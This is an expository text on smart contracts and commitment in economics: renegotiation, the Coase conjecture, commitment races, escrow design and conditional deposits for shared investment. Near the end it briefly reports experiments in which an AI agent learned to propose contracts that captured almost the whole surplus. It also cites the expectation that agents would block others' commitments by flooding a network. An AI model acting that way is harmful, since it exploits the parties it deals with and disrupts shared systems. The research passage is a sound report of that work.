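Once the contractor has finished the work, the risk in its pay no longer affects its effort. If the principal is sure the work was careful, she can offer a guaranteed 16 in place of the original contract, which costs her 17.78 on average. But a contractor that expects this offer will work carelessly and take the 16. If the principal is sure the work was careless, she will offer only 9, and then the contractor might as well have worked carefully and kept the original contract.

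In equilibrium, the contractor therefore works carefully only some of the time, and the principal remains unsure whether he did. She can still offer a guaranteed 9, which only a careless contractor would accept. If she offers careful contractors a safer contract, careless ones will want it too, and she has to pay the careless ones more than 9 to keep them from taking it.

With these payments, offering a safer contract is profitable once the chance of careful work is above about 63%. The original contract can therefore support careful work in at most 63% of jobs, compared with all jobs if renegotiation were impossible. Higher payments would raise this share, but never to 100%. This problem does not arise in the base example, because the contractor there does not mind risk and so has no reason to pay for a safer contract.

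A smart contract does not necessarily prevent such a deal. The principal can pay the contractor a fixed sum today in return for whatever the program pays out later. A second smart contract could receive the payout and pass it to the principal, making the new agreement as binding as the old one.

Fines to a third party are harder to undo, because once a program has sent 6 to a charity, the two sides cannot recover it by renegotiating. But they can agree beforehand to avoid whatever triggers the fine. Gans doubts that a blockchain could reliably prevent renegotiation when the stakes are high enough for the parties to accept the cost of going to court.

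### A seller who can replace the contract

Limited commitment can also hurt a seller. Suppose the research firm sells a permanent licence for its name-matching software, which costs nothing to copy. The manufacturer values the licence at 10 with probability 0.8 and at 4 with probability 0.2, and only the manufacturer knows which. If the firm could commit to charging 10 forever, it would earn 8 on average.

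Without that commitment, the firm will lower its price after a refusal, since a manufacturer that refused 10 may value the licence at only 4. A manufacturer that values it at 10 can anticipate this. If it expects a price of 4 in the next period and would lose 1% of its gain by waiting, it will pay at most 10 − 0.99 × 6 = 4.06 now. The faster the firm can make new offers, the closer its profit falls to 4.

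Economists call this the Coase conjecture, after Ronald Coase. Doval and Skreta (2020) describe it in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* as the claim that a monopolist without commitment loses essentially all its profit. In this example, the firm keeps 4 because even the least interested customer would pay that much.

A price locked at 10 would solve the firm's problem. Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes (2023), in *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture*, show that the firm can earn more than 4 with a much weaker commitment. In their model, the seller can write a contract that covers all future periods but may replace it in any period. They prove that the seller's profit stays above the low valuation by an amount that does not shrink to zero, however little the buyer and seller lose by waiting a period.

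In slides with the same title, Brzustowski, Georgiadis and Szentes (2021) construct a contract of this kind. Applied to the licence, it works as follows:

1. The manufacturer reports its valuation to the program, which does not pass the report on to the firm.
2. A manufacturer that reports 10 has a five-in-six chance of buying immediately at 5.5.
3. In each later period, a manufacturer that has not yet bought has a small chance of buying at the valuation it reported. If waiting one period costs 1%, this chance is about 1.7%.

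A manufacturer that values the licence at 10 could report 4 and wait for the lower price, for a gain of 6. But it would probably wait a long time, which reduces the value of that gain to 3.75. It expects the same amount from an honest report, 5/6 × (10 − 5.5).

The firm also has a reason to keep the contract. After the first period, only 40% of the remaining manufacturers value the licence at 10. A new price of either 4 or 10 would bring in 4 on average, while keeping the existing contract is worth about 4.04.

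| Illustration | Firm's gain | Manufacturer's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm commits to a price of 10 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Firm can only make quick new offers | about 4 | about 4.8 | about 8.8 |
| Long contract that the firm may replace | 5 | 3 | 8 |

Under the long contract, the firm gains 1 and the manufacturer loses 1.8. The difference of 0.8 is lost because some sales happen late. A contractor's better commitment tools therefore may not benefit a principal who is buying.

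The result depends on the assumptions that there are two possible valuations, the seller makes all the offers, the buyer can refuse to trade in any period, and the contract continues unless the seller replaces it. The slides state the result for the seller's best equilibrium, so other equilibria may be less profitable.

The contract needs a program that can follow a long, partly random schedule and keep the buyer's report secret. If the seller saw a report of 4, it would sell at 4 immediately, and every buyer would then report 4. The seller can discard the contract whenever it likes, so the result is not evidence that an unchangeable ledger protects a seller's profit, despite the paper's title.

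Most blockchains make the contents of smart contracts public, as Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) note in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*. To use the contract on such a blockchain, the firm would have to hide the report with encryption or protected hardware. Alternatively, a third party that both sides trust could run the program on an ordinary server.

### The advantage of committing first

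Landis and Schwartzbach study commitments that nobody can revoke and that can depend on other players' commitments. In one of their examples, the first player chooses whether to give a coin to the second, who can then start a nuclear war that ruins both. Normally, the second player cannot get the coin by threatening war, because it would not carry out the threat. If it can first lock in a program that starts the war unless it receives the coin, the first player hands over the coin.

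The same tactic can bring back hold-up, even with a locked price, if payment depends on the buyer's own confirmation. Suppose the program releases the 7 only after the manufacturer confirms delivery. Once the firm has built the tool, the manufacturer locks a second program that will confirm delivery only if the firm pays it 6. The firm can no longer recover its investment, so it pays the 6 to collect the 7. It loses 5 overall, compared with a loss of 1 when the two sides split the value.

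Landis and Schwartzbach call a game resilient if its equilibria stay the same when players can make such commitments in any order. They tested two published escrow designs and found that only one was resilient.

In the design that fails, which is for digital goods, the seller publishes a hash of the file and both sides put down a deposit. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the program compares the file's hash with the published one. A buyer who disputes the correct file loses the deposit.

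Suppose the file is worth 10, the price is 7 and the deposit is 2. The seller can lock a program that sends the wrong file unless the buyer has committed to dispute the right file. Complying gives the buyer 10 − 7 − 2 = 1, more than the 0 from a failed sale, so the buyer complies and loses the deposit.

The seller gains nothing from this attack, so it matters only if the seller wants to hurt the buyer when doing so is free. In the simplified design, a deposit above 3 would prevent it, because the buyer would prefer no sale. In the full design, the seller can also submit a meaningless file, in which case a larger deposit does not help.

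The resilient design uses an outside judge. The buyer deposits the price and can dispute the delivery by adding a further deposit. The seller can then concede or add a matching deposit, in which case the judge decides who is honest. The judge may be wrong, but less than half the time. A seller has no reason to provoke a false dispute, because the judge might decide against it. The program again needs outside information, but only when the two sides disagree.

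Checking for resilience is practical with two parties who each see every move. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that it can be computationally hard with more parties. A principal who wants to check an escrow contract before signing it therefore has a good reason to keep it simple.

The gains from going first may also encourage AI agents to compete for that position. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) cite experiments in which an agent learned to propose contracts that gave it almost the entire surplus. They expect agents to try to block others' commitments, for instance by flooding the network with traffic. Whoever decides the order of transactions on a blockchain can also see other people's transactions and insert their own just before or after them.

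One remedy is for each side to submit a sealed commitment and for the program to open all the commitments at once. Neither side can then use its commitment to threaten the other before the other has committed.

### Conditional deposits

Commitments can make everyone better off when several parties have to invest and each would rather leave the cost to the others. Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, let each player commit to a rule that sets its investment according to what the others invest. Unlike the programs that read each other's code, these rules refer only to the others' actions. A smart contract could carry them out like this:

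1. Each player submits a rule and a deposit that covers the most it might have to invest.
2. The program looks for a set of investments that satisfies all the rules at once.
3. It makes those investments and returns the unused money.

Suppose four manufacturers can fund a shared sanctions database. Each can invest 0, 1, 2 or 3 units, and every unit invested is worth 0.5 to each manufacturer. A manufacturer that invests a unit on its own pays 1 and gets back 0.5, so none does. If all four invest 3, each gains 0.5 × 12 − 3 = 3.

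Gudmundsson and Hougaard recommend the rule "invest the average of what the others invest, rounded down". If all four manufacturers use it, they can all invest 3. If one insists on investing nothing, the other three cannot stay at 3, because each sees an average of 2. When they fall to 2, the average becomes 1.33, so they fall to 1. The average is then 0.67, so they fall to 0. The manufacturer that tried to get the database for free gains 0 instead of 3.

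The rule is also safe, because a manufacturer that follows it never gains less than 0, whatever the others invest. No fixed investment could guarantee it more. When success depends on the smallest contribution, as when one unchecked supplier can spoil the whole database, Gudmundsson and Hougaard recommend matching the lowest investment among the others.

These rules do not guarantee the good outcome. If all four manufacturers match the average, everyone investing nothing also satisfies their rules. The model assumes that players judge a set of rules by the best outcome it allows, so in practice the program should select the highest investments that satisfy the rules. With four or more players, every outcome has some set of rules that can support it, including very bad outcomes, although requiring safe rules excludes the worst.

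Timing matters here too. Suppose one manufacturer publicly commits to contributing 0 before the other three write their rules. The other three can still gain by matching one another's contributions and ignoring the first manufacturer's. If each invests 3, each gains 0.5 × 9 − 3 = 1.5, and the first manufacturer gains 4.5. Sealed deposits would protect the other three, since the first manufacturer could no longer show them that it had committed to contribute nothing.

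The method works for the database because the investment is money, which the program already holds. If the manufacturers had promised careful research instead, the program would need someone to report whether they had done it.
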